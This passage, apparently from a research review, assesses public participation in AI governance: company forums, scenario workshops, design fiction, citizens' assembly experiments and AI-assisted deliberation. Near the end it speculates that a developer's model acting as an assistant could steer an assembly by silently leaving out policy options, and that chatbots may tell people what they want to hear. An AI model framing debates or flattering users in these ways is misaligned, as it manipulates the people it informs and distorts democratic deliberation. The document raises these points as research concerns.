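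The participants liked agents for routine tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted an agent to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

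The forum's guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users saw the most value in them. The second is a market research question. A participant who thought companies should not yet sell agents that can spend money could say so in the discussion, but that would not answer either question. Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the topics as complex questions that companies were already considering, so the topics also came from the industry.

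Neither Stanford's account nor Meta's names a product that changed as a result of the forum. Cohere's chief AI officer said that the findings "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which describes public agreement with the company's existing plans. Even if all six companies now require approval before a payment, the forum might not be the cause. A month before the forum, OpenAI's rules already instructed agents to agree the limits of a task with the user and to take care over actions that are hard to reverse.

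Stanford planned another forum for 2026, with more companies and a broader scope. The forum's influence would be easier to trace if the companies published their current approval rules beforehand.

### The decisions that companies opened

| Exercise | What participants could address | Kind of decision | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Rules for a chatbot | Model's behaviour | An experimental model, and one principle in Claude 3 |
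| AI Risk Prioritization, 2023 | What would make AI safe for the public | Closest to a company's aims, but OpenAI promised only to respond | None identified |
| Recursive Public, 2023 | Priorities for governing AI, then cultural differences in answers | Wide agenda with no decision attached, then a model's behaviour | None identified |
| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | Principles for chatbots | Model's behaviour | None identified |
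| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | Preferred answers to selected requests | Model's behaviour | Changes to the Model Spec, including the rule on political content |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | Uses of agents and controls over them | Product rules | None identified |

No company asked participants whether it should release a model or how fast it should develop the next one. Yet when OpenAI launched its grants, it wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight" and described the grants as a step towards overseeing superintelligence.

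The companies give several reasons for consulting the public. OpenAI wrote that no individual, company or country should dictate how AI behaves, and it now names legitimacy as a key goal of collective alignment. Huang and colleagues argue that developers should not decide alone how AI behaves. Meta says it wants to understand what people expect of agents as they take on more tasks. There are also commercial reasons. A company loses users if its chatbot annoys them, and one of the three goals at the start of OpenAI's Model Spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate".

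One objection is that the most important decision is which question to ask, and that this is settled before the public takes part. A thousand people can change how a model talks about elections without discussing whether the company should build a model capable of rigging an election. If 80% of them agreed on how the model should talk and the company cited this as public support for its plans, that would be citizenwashing.

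Companies can fairly defend asking the public about chatbot behaviour. People can judge a chatbot's answers without technical training, the company can act on their judgement quickly, and outsiders can check whether it did. Questions about the pace of development are harder to answer well, and a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. But these reasons justify starting with behaviour better than they justify asking about nothing else. A company could, for example, ask a panel what evidence to publish before releasing a model, which the panel could answer without predicting rivals' plans. Campaigners who want the public to judge the pace of development have proposed assemblies not run by developers.

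### How much a changed rule proves

OpenAI's new sentence on political content is some of the most direct evidence that public input changed an AI company's rules. Climate researchers gave almost no weight to governments' own claims to have followed citizens' advice, and OpenAI's claim deserves the same suspicion. But changes to OpenAI's rules are easier to trace than changes to climate policy, because dated versions of the rules are public and this change is one sentence long. The company also released the participants' responses, so outsiders can check whether participants supported the change.

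Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI would have made the change anyway. Its reviewers weighed the public's preferences alongside changes already under way, and the company had been promising more intellectual freedom since at least February. The new sentence also mostly restates what the old rule implied, since a speech in favour of a candidate is general persuasive political content. The participants probably influenced the wording, but the evidence that they changed what the rule allowed is weaker.

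Changing a model's written rules also does not guarantee that its behaviour will change. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind the text. Anthropic's experiment did measure a change in behaviour, but mainly in a model that the company did not sell. A developer could measure the effect of public input on a commercial model by training one version with the rules that the public proposed and one without them, then publishing how their answers differ.

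Even that would be evidence about a narrow matter. A company gives up little when it lets the public adjust how a chatbot handles campaign speeches, and it can reverse the change in the next version. A company that delayed a profitable model because a panel objected would lose revenue and perhaps its lead, so one such delay would be stronger evidence of the public's power over AI than many edits to the Model Spec.

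## Evaluations of scenario workshops and design fiction

Most scenario workshops end without a vote, and most design fiction is meant only to provoke a reaction from its audience. Evaluating these methods only by whether they change decisions would miss much of their purpose.

Suppose a school district invites parents and officials to a workshop on AI tutors. The parents may leave better informed and more ready to speak at meetings. The officials may consider an option they had not thought of, such as keeping one school free of AI tutors. They may also make a different decision than they otherwise would have. Any of these can happen without the others. If the officials work out the cost of the AI-free school and then reject the idea, the workshop has widened the range of futures they considered without changing their decision.

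Few evaluations go beyond an end-of-day questionnaire, which can capture what the parents learned. To detect a new option, a researcher also needs a record of the options from before the workshop, and to detect a changed decision, the kind of counterfactual evidence that Pfeffer's team gathered for climate assemblies.

### Who took part in the computing studies

Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 computing papers, published between January 2015 and January 2025, that used scenarios to explore new technologies. Twenty-one were mainly about AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later. In 56 papers, people other than the authors took part in some way, but these participants were often professionals. One study, for example, surveyed AI researchers about their ethical concerns. People with no professional background in the technology or its field of use wrote or judged the scenarios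 in 38 papers (64%).

| Level of participation | What participants could do | Papers | Papers in which only non-experts wrote the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank, rate or comment on what the researchers had prepared | 21 | 0 |
| Include | Alter the researchers' scenarios | 13 | 2 |
| Collaborate | Help create the scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 | 5 |
| Own | Design the exercise and decide its outcome | 5 | 5 |

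Even at the highest level, people have authority only over the exercise. In one of the five papers at that level, computing students practised thinking about ethics by writing stories in the style of the television series *Black Mirror*. They had full control over their stories, but this gave them no control over the technologies they wrote about.

Barnett and colleagues recorded who wrote and judged the scenarios in 59 studies, in what medium and for what purpose. They did not record whether anyone acted on the results. The most common purpose, in 22 papers, was to find out what people needed or valued, usually so that designers could improve a technology. Only a few papers dealt with regulation.

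The review shows that scenarios can include people whom a written briefing would exclude. One team drew storyboards for a remote Moroccan community where many people cannot read, and another recorded audio scenarios for people who are blind or have low vision.

### Ordinary people's hopes for generative AI

In *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (2025), Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues asked 76 people in Nigeria, Japan and Germany what a desirable future would look like now that AI can generate text and images. The participants first tried a chatbot and an image generator. They then mapped the technology's consequences in rings, with the consequences in each ring following from those in the ring inside it, and judged how likely and serious the most important ones were. Finally, they described the future they wanted and worked backwards to the steps it required. This took six hours, or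 three and a half in Japan.

All 14 groups gave generative AI a place in their desired future, although the instructions on their worksheets made this optional. Each group had spent the workshop on a question that assumed the technology was already in use, which makes it hard to reject at the end. Ten of the 14 chose education, where the question was "What if personal genAI learning companions were the new standard in education?" The participants were also well disposed towards AI from the start. They had volunteered, 71% had a bachelor's degree, and their average attitude to AI was positive in all three countries.

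Some evidence suggests that the framing did not fully determine participants' answers. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures*, by Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, describes the whole series of dialogues, which reached 284 people in six countries. Some groups discussed facial processing, such as face recognition by the police, and their questions also assumed that the technology was in use. Depending on the country, 75% to 100% of these participants thought it could be part of a desirable future, compared with 96% to 100% for generative AI. Participants in India and Germany were more critical than the others. As with the Commission's panel on virtual worlds, randomly splitting participants between opposite questions would show how much the framing mattered.

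The participants added practical detail that depended on where they lived. Nigerian groups wanted tools that were cheap and worked on slow connections, and one suggested that the government develop its own. Japanese groups worried that AI would widen the gap between people who could use it and people who could not. German groups talked most about regulation. Only two of the 14 groups raised harm to the environment, and none explicitly discussed deliberate disinformation.

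Wider participation may not reduce developers' influence. When participants were asked which institutions they trusted most to make AI safe, 72% of the Nigerians chose the companies that develop it, more than chose any other institution. In Germany, 74% chose an international institute run by experts, as did 70% in Japan. Nearly all the Nigerians had little or no trust in their own government institutions, which probably helps to explain the difference.

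The clearest effect was on the participants. In Japan 91% said they had learned how other people see AI, as did 83% in Germany. Among the Nigerians, 93% said they had learned how AI can affect society. Participants' feelings about AI hardly changed. Hohendanner and colleagues turned the groups' ideas into recommendations for developers, researchers, governments and others, but they collected their last data on the day of each workshop, so the study cannot show whether anyone acted on them. The Nigerian and Japanese participants were confident that such dialogues could help align AI with ordinary people's views, rating this 4.5 and 4.7 out of 5.

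### Agreeing on the vision, disagreeing on the law

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-day participatory workshop about how much of an AI system, from its code to its training data, developers should make public. The organisers invited people with experience of open-source software, AI ethics and related fields, not the general public. Of the 75 who registered, most were from the United States. About 55% worked in academia, 15% in industry and 9% in government.

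The organisers asked participants to picture the world they wanted to live in ten years later. The small groups largely agreed on shared prosperity, democratic control of AI, personal choice and a healthy environment, but they disagreed about what should be done to get there. Some proposals would protect the developers of open models from legal penalties, while others would hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen. One group wrote both that openness should be compulsory and that systems should be closed when necessary to protect marginalised communities.

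A report written after the opening session would therefore have described something close to consensus. Devine and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Recursive Public project, where people agreed on broad priorities for AI and then split over a narrower question. A workshop on the future of AI that only asks participants for a vision will exaggerate how much they agree. It will also give officials little they can use, because few governments oppose broad goals such as shared prosperity.

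Smith and colleagues chose not to push for consensus, and they see the disagreements as a useful result. But they found most of these disagreements by comparing written proposals afterwards rather than by watching participants argue. Some might have disappeared with another hour of discussion. For example, a developer could be safe from prosecution for releasing a model and still be liable for ignoring a known danger. The workshop produced a list of actions and a research agenda, but the study did not measure whether anyone adopted either.

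### Letting ChatGPT write the scenarios

*Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes a workshop in the Swedish town of Borås. Ten managers of the municipal energy and environment company, which was planning its future recycling system, imagined the company's future. Residents did not take part.

In many scenario workshops, participants choose the elements of each scenario but do not see the experts write it. Persson and colleagues wanted to fix this weakness. In Borås, two groups of managers each chose one direction for each of seven trends, such as whether energy would be abundant, volatile in price or scarce. The facilitators gave these choices to ChatGPT, and the managers discussed the drafts and helped revise them the same day. However, the managers still did not see the scenarios being written, because they were listening to a presentation while ChatGPT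 generated the text.

The choices allowed 288 combinations, yet the two groups made the same choice on four of the seven trends. Both imagined complex products, more reuse, digital tracking of most materials and as much recycling as possible. They differed on how people would sort waste, energy prices, and whether public bodies or private firms would manage most waste. Managers of a recycling company may naturally imagine a future with plenty of recycling. If the facilitators had assigned some combinations at random, the managers would have had to think about less comfortable ones.

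ChatGPT also added judgements that were not in the instructions. In one scenario, the instructions had public bodies managing most of the waste, and the draft added that this made the system more efficient. In the other, private firms managed most of it, and the draft attributed poor coordination to this. Managers of a municipal company might not think to object to a draft that favours public management. They did notice that ChatGPT had presented at least one trend as good when some of them thought it was bad, and this started a discussion. The study used an early model, GPT-3.5, but a newer model could add opinions in ways that are harder to notice.

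Six of the ten managers answered a survey in the following weeks. On average they agreed that the workshop had given them new perspectives, that they felt some ownership of the scenarios, and that ChatGPT had added value. There was no comparison group, so a workshop with a human writer might have done just as well. Three of the six thought the scenario they had helped create captured the future best, which Persson and colleagues take as a sign that people did not favour their own work. But there were four scenarios, so managers choosing at random would have picked their own only a quarter of the time, and six answers are too few to show whether they favoured their own.

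The managers' discussions became the basis for the company's strategy work, a more direct route to a decision than any of the public workshops had. Persson and colleagues do not report what the company decided or what it would have decided without them.

### What officials did afterwards

*Democratising Futures, Reinvigorating Democracy?* (Trowbridge, 2024) followed up on workshops that teams ran in three European municipalities between 2021 and 2023. Residents told stories about their experience of local democracy and built visions of its future from collages, photographs and building blocks. Municipal staff later answered a questionnaire about what had happened to the results.

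All three municipalities had used the results to some extent in pilot projects in the same research programme. Some had also used them in their wider work, to set priorities for neighbourhoods or to inform local and regional development strategies. Other uses were more modest, such as team-building.

One staff member wrote that the findings often needed political initiative and that drastic changes "may be risky" with elections coming. Another said the municipality lacked experience in using such findings. Colleagues elsewhere in the administration trusted statistics and opinion polls more, because they knew how to use them and could gather them faster. A collage does not specify what a budget officer should fund, and it goes unused if nobody has the job of working that out.

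This evidence is better than a satisfaction survey, but the respondents had helped to run the workshops, and nobody compared drafts of the strategies from before and after. A strategy that a workshop "informed" might have contained the same policies without it. The obstacles the respondents reported are more believable than the successes, since they had no reason to invent obstacles.

Participatory scenarios have a longer record in environmental policy, where researchers have used them for decades to plan for changes in farming, water and forests. In 2015 Elisa Oteros-Rozas and colleagues published a review of 23 of their own local projects. They concluded that the projects had helped people to learn and to understand one another, but that researchers still needed to monitor much more systematically whether collective action followed.

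Some environmental planners have used scenarios at a more promising stage, while a policy is still a draft and can be changed. In the mid-2010s, an international research programme on farming and climate change helped the Cambodian government to test a draft climate plan for agriculture against several regional scenarios. Readers can compare the draft with the final plan to see what changed. However, most accounts of such work come from the researchers who ran it, and the participants were mainly officials and specialists, not farmers chosen by lot.

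### Playing out an AI race

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares the ways people explore the future of AI and concludes that role-play deserves more attention. Novels and films reach the most people, but they have to entertain, they tend to depict AI as robots, and nobody holds their creators accountable if they mislead. Specialists writing about their own field argue carefully but have a limited perspective, and their predictions have a poor record. Surveys can establish what people believe but don't explain why they believe it.

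In a role-play, players act as governments, companies or other groups and respond to one another's moves. An author writing alone has to supply both sides of a negotiation and may make one of them too obliging. A player whose rival breaks a treaty has to decide how to respond, and may do something no author would have thought of. Avin also suggests that experts could prepare and circulate realistic scenarios as templates for any interested group to play.

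When Avin wrote the chapter, he knew of no participatory workshops on the long-term future of AI. His argument led directly to *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which teams play rival states and companies as AI becomes more powerful. In 2024 its designers and facilitators looked back on 43 games over four years and described recurring patterns, including destabilising races, fragile international agreements and sudden crises. These are the facilitators' impressions of a game whose rules they had helped to write. If the rules reward speed, players will race, so races in the game are not independent evidence that real governments would race.

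The players are usually people who already study AI or work on it, in policy or related fields, and those in the tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* came from much the same group. This limits what the games can show about public reactions. If nobody plays a nurses' union or an angry town, the facilitator has to decide how such people would respond, or leave them out. Avin warns that a game can stall when some players know much less than others, which is a difficulty for mixed groups. But a nurse can play a nurses' union well without understanding AI training, while a specialist in that role would have to guess how the union would respond.

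### Fiction for ministries

Professionals usually make design fiction, but in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026), members of the public made it. In two workshops in 2024 and 2025, 14 people, including students, journalists, priests and retirees, used Lego, Play-Doh and scrap paper to build models of AI agents they could imagine in their communities. In a third workshop, 43 people from government, industry, research and charities placed each model on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 and discussed whether it would work and what it would need.

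The third workshop put the objects in front of people who could act on them. But the original makers did not attend, so they could not object if an official misunderstood their idea or dropped the part they cared about. Schneiders and colleagues regret this and now think that participants should stay involved throughout. The officials and experts also mostly judged feasibility, the question to which the public can add least. They could have discussed which agents they would be willing to pay for or forbid.

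Governments have also commissioned fiction. The best-known case is the French armed forces ministry's Red Team Défense, which began work around 2020. Science fiction writers and illustrators worked with scientists and military staff to imagine threats that France might face between 2030 and 2060. In one published story, people displaced by climate change help to form a pirate nation at sea. The writers were asked to think of threats that military planners would not, and the ministry did not have to act on their ideas.

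The ministry published some of the scenarios and kept others secret. Secrecy may have made the work more useful, because officers can discuss real weaknesses only if enemies can't read what they say, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out what the officers did next. The ministry ended the programme in 2023 and started a successor called Radar, so officials presumably thought the exercise was worth the money. That isn't evidence that it changed a weapon, budget or doctrine. The public had no part in the programme except to read the stories afterwards.

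For a project called *The Future of Government 2030+*, the European Commission's EU Policy Lab held workshops with citizens and asked design students to turn some of the ideas into concrete proposals. The project produced four scenarios, including "Private Algocracy", in which large technology companies govern through the data they hold, and "DIY Democracy", in which citizens organise public services themselves. The lab also made a game in which players take on roles and negotiate over policy in these futures.

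Producing a report and a game does not show that a programme affected decisions. An official who plays the game may see for the first time that a company could run a public service well and still leave citizens with no one to vote out. To show that this insight influenced policy, the lab would need to find the same concern in a later policy paper and establish that it was absent from earlier ones. Neither the French programme nor the European one has a public record that allows this comparison.

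### Prizes for hopeful futures

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, offered up to $100,000 in prizes for descriptions of a good world in 2045. Teams submitted a timeline, short stories about daily life, answers to a set of questions, and a piece of art, music or video. The institute reasoned that people have plenty of stories about AI disasters but few about a future they would want to live in, which makes it hard to know what to aim for.

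The contest rules required every entry to describe a world that was not dystopian and in which artificial general intelligence had existed for at least five years. A team that thought the best future was one in which nobody had built such a system could not submit that future. The German, Japanese and Nigerian groups, by contrast, were allowed to leave generative AI out. A contest about living well with advanced AI can reasonably require entries to include it, but those entries are then not evidence that people want advanced AI.

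The teams also selected themselves, as in any open contest, and had to be able to produce fiction, political analysis and a work of art. Judges chose the winners, which gives vivid worlds an advantage over likely ones. The institute is funded by donations. The largest came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and an early one came from Elon Musk, who later founded the AI developer xAI. Donors can have influence without interfering, because their choice of which institutes to fund affects who gets to decide which futures deserve a prize.

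The Foresight Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit that promotes advanced technologies, runs a similar programme called Existential Hope. The name comes from a 2015 paper by the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, who used it to mean the chance that the future turns out far better than expected. The programme publishes interviews, mainly with scientists, technologists and philosophers, and teaches people to build imaginary worlds. It too depends on donors, and most of its audience already likes thinking about technology.

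In 2025 the programme published two scenarios of the year 2035. In one of them, societies get most of the benefits of AI from powerful tools for particular jobs, without building general systems that act on their own. This scenario adds to the range of published futures, because the best-known scenarios treat such systems as almost inevitable. However, a small expert project produced it, which suggests that widening the range of futures is a separate task from widening the group of people who write them. A contest can attract hundreds of new authors and still confine them to one kind of future.

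### Imagination before the decision

Critics complain that speculative work ends up in galleries, journals and workshops, where it impresses people who already agree with it. The computing review lends this some support, since it covers ten years of research but gives no figure for follow-up. No minister was due to receive the winning entries from the contests. Officials from Trowbridge's municipalities did attend, but the municipalities still struggled to use what the residents had made.

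Defenders reply that critics look for effects too late in the process, after the policy options have been set. Scenarios and fiction are meant to influence officials earlier, while they are still deciding what the problem is. On this view, a workshop that adds a fourth policy to a list of three has succeeded even if the government picks one of the original three.

The reply is reasonable, but if the only claimed effect is on the imagination, and nobody checks whose imagination changed or how, no result could count against the method. The work also has to reach the people who make decisions. An exhibition may give a visitor a new idea about AI in hospitals, but for that idea to affect a hospital contract, the official drafting the contract has to have it too.

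Researchers can check whether public participation widened the range of options an authority considered, as Pfeffer's team did for climate assemblies. The same method would work for a scenario workshop if the organisers saved the authority's list of options from before the workshop, the scenarios as the participants wrote them, and the papers that officials wrote afterwards. If an option first appears in the later papers, in wording close to the participants', that is good evidence that it came from the workshop. Testimony from an official about the option's origin, such as the CIMULACT evaluators obtained, would strengthen that evidence.

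A randomised trial would be stronger still. For example, 20 local authorities about to write a policy on AI in schools could take part, with ten chosen by lot to hold a workshop with parents, pupils and teachers first. People who did not know which authorities had held one would then read all 20 sets of planning papers and look for any serious option missing from the authority's original list. If they found such an option in six of the ten authorities with a workshop and two of the ten without, the workshops would look useful. But if workshops made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in six, so a convincing trial would need more authorities or a bigger effect.

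The readers would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious option. An option should count if officials estimated its cost, asked for legal advice on it or put it to a committee, even if they then turned it down, but not if they only thanked residents for the idea.

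## Experiments on deliberation and on how the public reacts to it

Experiments have varied what members of the public read, what they discuss, and whether an AI system helps them discuss it. These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than case histories, but they measure effects only on opinions and written proposals. Nobody seems to have chosen governments at random to receive an assembly's advice, so no experiment directly measures whether assemblies change decisions.

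### When a government ignores its assembly

Governments often hope that people will accept an unwelcome decision more readily if ordinary citizens helped to make it. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, tested this on 1,309 Irish citizens. The researchers first asked respondents whether the state should pay every adult €200 a week in place of most other benefits. Each respondent then read an invented account in which the decision went against their view. A third read that no citizens' assembly had met. Another third read that an assembly had agreed with them but that the final decision went the other way. The rest read that an assembly had recommended the outcome they disliked. Parliament made the final decision in half of the accounts, and voters made it by referendum in the other half.

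Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, gave 3,102 people in Flanders, Belgium, invented newspaper articles about spending an extra €10 million on transport. In some articles, an assembly of 50 citizens chosen by lot recommended two measures, and the Flemish government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without an assembly.

| Effect, compared with no assembly | Ireland (0–10 scale) | Flanders (1–7 scale) |
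|---|---|---|
| Advice followed: fairness of the process | +0.96 | +0.64 |
| Advice followed: acceptance of the decision | +0.58 | +0.45 |
| Advice ignored: fairness of the process | +0.45 | −0.64 |
| Advice ignored: acceptance of the decision | +0.14, too small to distinguish from zero | −0.53 |

In both experiments, people thought better of a decision when the authorities followed the assembly. The results differed when the authorities ignored it. In Ireland, an ignored assembly still produced about half the gain in perceived fairness and did no measurable harm. In Flanders, people were less satisfied than if the government had never held an assembly, and trust in the Flemish government fell by about a quarter of a point.

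The comparison groups may explain much of this difference. Germann and colleagues told every respondent beforehand that the question could go to an assembly, so the Irish comparison group knew that the authorities had chosen not to hold one. The Flemish comparison group read nothing about assemblies. Ignoring an assembly may look better than choosing not to hold one, but worse than never raising the idea. Irish respondents may also have been less surprised to see an assembly ignored, because governments in Ireland have often followed only part of an assembly's advice.

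The Irish design also makes it hard to separate two reasons why people might accept a decision. The decision always went against the respondent's preference, so any assembly whose advice was followed had also disagreed with the respondent. Some people may have accepted the decision because the authorities had listened to citizens, and others because a group of informed citizens disagreed with them.

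People were also slightly less satisfied when the government adopted only one of the two Flemish measures than when there was no assembly, by 0.15 to 0.32 points depending on the question. Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result as exploratory, but it matters because governments usually adopt only part of what an assembly recommends. Guides for organisers advise explaining why a recommendation was refused, but Van Dijk and Lefevere did not test whether an explanation could soften the reaction.

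The Flemish sample overrepresented men, older people and graduates, and the Irish one underrepresented people with little education or little interest in politics. The Irish gains came mainly from people with low trust in politicians, the group governments presumably most want to win back. But a referendum raised perceived fairness by 1.47 points, more than an assembly did even when the authorities followed the assembly's advice.

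Respondents in both experiments could see only whether the recommendation matched the decision, not whether the government had already planned to do what the assembly recommended. A government could therefore earn the same goodwill through citizenwashing, by commissioning an assembly likely to endorse its plans. The Flemish evidence indicates that cherry-picking hurts a government politically, but successful citizenwashing might not do so until someone exposes it.

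A careful process may not earn a mini-public much trust by itself. Már and Gastil (2021) found that giving voters specific information about how a mini-public worked did not make it seem more legitimate. One result even suggested that people trusted it less when they knew it had heard balanced testimony. Yet a mini-public's findings informed and swayed voters more than a conventional voter pamphlet did, largely regardless of whether voters trusted the mini-public.

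### What discussion does to opinions about AI

Deliberative polls often compare participants with people who only answer the surveys. A Norwegian poll in 2022 used a stricter control, a comparison group that also deliberated, but about carbon capture. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports that the other group discussed three ways the state might use AI: to choose which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, to decide where refugees should settle, and to help decide who gets parole. *Enhancing public sector AI* (Arnesen) describes the five-hour online event, in which participants read a briefing, talked in small groups with an automated moderator, and questioned experts.

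The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), reports that the 118 people who discussed AI became more supportive of all three uses, by 0.85 to 1.00 points on a seven-point scale compared with the 89 controls. The discussion group's average view of using AI in parole moved from slightly opposed to slightly in favour.

The controls also attended a well-run event, so attendance alone cannot explain the change. But the participants received the briefing, the experts and the discussion together. A third group that only read the briefing would have shown whether talking added anything, and a fourth with a more critical briefing would have shown how far the organisers could influence the result. The researchers measured opinions on the day of the event, so the change may have faded afterwards. They had drawn 24,001 names from the population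 register, and 207 people took part, less than 1%. Of the participants, 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of those drawn.

Discussion can reduce people's support for a technology. Support fell for most proposals in Taiwan's deliberative poll on AI, and for nearly every product at the American forum on human enhancement. Whether support rises or falls seems to depend on the subject and the briefing, so an organiser who knows both can probably guess the result in advance.

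Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports on an American poll in October 2025 that was larger than the Norwegian one, with 202 participants from across the country and 273 controls. The participants discussed proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that help to make decisions about jobs, health care and housing. Neither the American nor the Norwegian participants discussed how companies should develop more capable models.

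A change of mind among 118 Norwegians matters little to national politics unless it lasts or spreads. In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, Van der Does and Jacquet (2023) reviewed 60 studies, published between 1999 and 2018, of "spillover effects", by which they mean long-term effects on participants and any effects on people who did not take part. They judged the evidence for most of these effects to be tentative because there was so little of it. The Irish and Flemish experiments have since added evidence about non-participants, but both recorded reactions immediately after people had read about an assembly, and many people never hear of a real assembly. Even in Ireland, where assemblies are unusually well known, about a third of voters in one survey had not heard of the Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18.

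### AI as a mediator

Assemblies are small partly because facilitators can listen to only a limited number of people. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with the "Habermas Machine", a system meant to ease this limit and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group wrote an opinion. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how strongly each member would endorse them. The members then criticised a draft, and the system revised it.

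The sample was 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator. This is a modest advantage, since 50% would have meant no preference. Writing statements is also only part of a facilitator's job. As *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, the system did not brief participants, so it could help only people who were already informed. *Habermolt* (2026) adds that participants still have to read, write and return, which limits how much discussion they can manage.

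A later paper from Tessler's group, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), describes "common ground" as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they do not deeply believe them. Such propositions help keep a discussion going, but a government could mistake them for a mandate. Suppose half of a group wants to halt the training of more capable AI models and the other half wants to speed it up. Everyone might endorse "Companies should develop AI responsibly", and a system that searches for widely acceptable wording is likely to settle on something similar. Human facilitators can also settle on such wording, but they do not have a model that scores each draft by its predicted support.

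### An AI assistant in Kirklees

*AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) reports a small study of whether AI could improve what citizens write. The researchers held two three-hour meetings in April 2026 in Ravensthorpe, Kirklees, in England. A community centre recruited 29 residents, mostly women of Pakistani background, because such communities rarely have a voice in climate policy. Fourteen people discussed local climate projects without AI. A week later, the other 15 did the same with an AI assistant that drew on scientific papers and council documents. The facilitators typed in the group's questions and read out the answers.

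Two council officers and a researcher then scored all the proposals from 0 to 10 without knowing which meeting had produced them.

| Scorer | Average without AI | Gain with AI | Gain as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First council officer | 5.1 | 1.6 | 31% |
| Second council officer | 4.9 | 1.7 | 34% |
| Researcher | 3.8 | 1.7 | 45% |

Spaiser and colleagues report an improvement of about 37%, which is the average of the three scorers' percentage gains. The gain in points was almost the same for all three, about 1.7, but it is a larger percentage for a harsher scorer because that scorer's starting scores are lower.

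The average also doesn't show that both groups produced some proposals that scored 7, 8 or 9, and that the group with AI wrote hardly any very weak ones. That group also wrote fewer proposals overall, 18 compared with 24. A council that plans to carry out only the best three ideas might therefore gain little from the assistant, while one that has to answer every proposal would save time.

Because there was only one meeting with the AI and one without, nobody can be sure that the AI caused the difference. Spaiser and colleagues do not report assigning people to the groups at random, and all three men were in the group without AI. The facilitators' charity had also run the session once before the second group met. The statistical tests treat the 42 proposals as independent, although people at only six tables wrote them. A convincing repeat would need perhaps 20 meetings, with the assistant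 assigned to meetings at random.

The assistant also slowed the discussion because members had to wait for its answers, which is probably why the group wrote fewer proposals. Some members rated their own knowledge of climate change lower afterwards, and the facilitators worried that people might come to discount their local knowledge. In one exchange the assistant called Ravensthorpe both a suburb and a rural area, an error any resident could have corrected. Both groups were equally satisfied with their meetings.

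### Who stays away

Even if people like an AI assistant once they have used it in a meeting, organisers first have to persuade them to come. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks such as summarising a discussion or checking facts, and randomly varied whether a person or an AI system would do each one. When AI would do the task, people were 0.30 points less interested in taking part and rated the expected quality of the discussion 0.29 points lower. The drop in interest is small compared with the typical variation between respondents, which was about two points.

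However, people who were wary of AI were put off most, while those who saw large benefits and few risks in it hardly minded. This is a bigger problem for an assembly on AI than for one on another topic, because it would skew the membership on the question under discussion. In the invented lottery described earlier, the operator could not fill a balanced panel if news of an AI facilitator put off just seven of the wary volunteers without degrees.

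Respondents also objected to AI doing the jobs that many researchers most want to give it, such as summarising and structuring arguments. They minded much less if AI checked facts. They were less favourable than the people who used the Habermas Machine, possibly because they were judging descriptions and had not seen any results. People deciding whether to answer an invitation have not seen any results either, so they may react in a similar way.

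### When a developer's model frames the debate

In Ravensthorpe, Yorkshire, a resident suggested asking the AI assistant how climate change affected the area. It listed floods, heatwaves, drought and wildfires. Members then began writing notes about flooding and crops, and one said she had not known about these effects. She had learned something useful, but the assistant had also determined much of what the group discussed. The assistant ran on Llama, a model made by Meta, and Meta has little to gain from residents' views on flooding.

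An assembly on AI would be different. Suppose its members ask an assistant what governments could do about the most capable models, and it suggests safety tests, transparency reports and public education. All three are sensible, and the answer contains no factual errors. But if the assistant leaves out licences, liability and a halt to training, the members may never discuss them, just as members of the Belgian panel on AI could not question trade unions because they had not been invited. The developer need not have intended the omission, since a model could pick up the developer's assumptions from training without anyone at the company noticing.

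*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides some evidence on how conversations with chatbots affect opinions. In the study, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic and the rest discussed travel. About half the policy questions were about chatbots, such as whether a chatbot may use a person's past conversations without telling them.

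People who discussed the policies tended to change their minds in the same direction as participants in earlier deliberative polls on the same questions, while those who talked about travel did not. On the chatbot questions, answers moved by an average of 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 10, though part of that is because people don't always give the same answer twice. Unlike the earlier polls, the conversations did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear, but did not test this.

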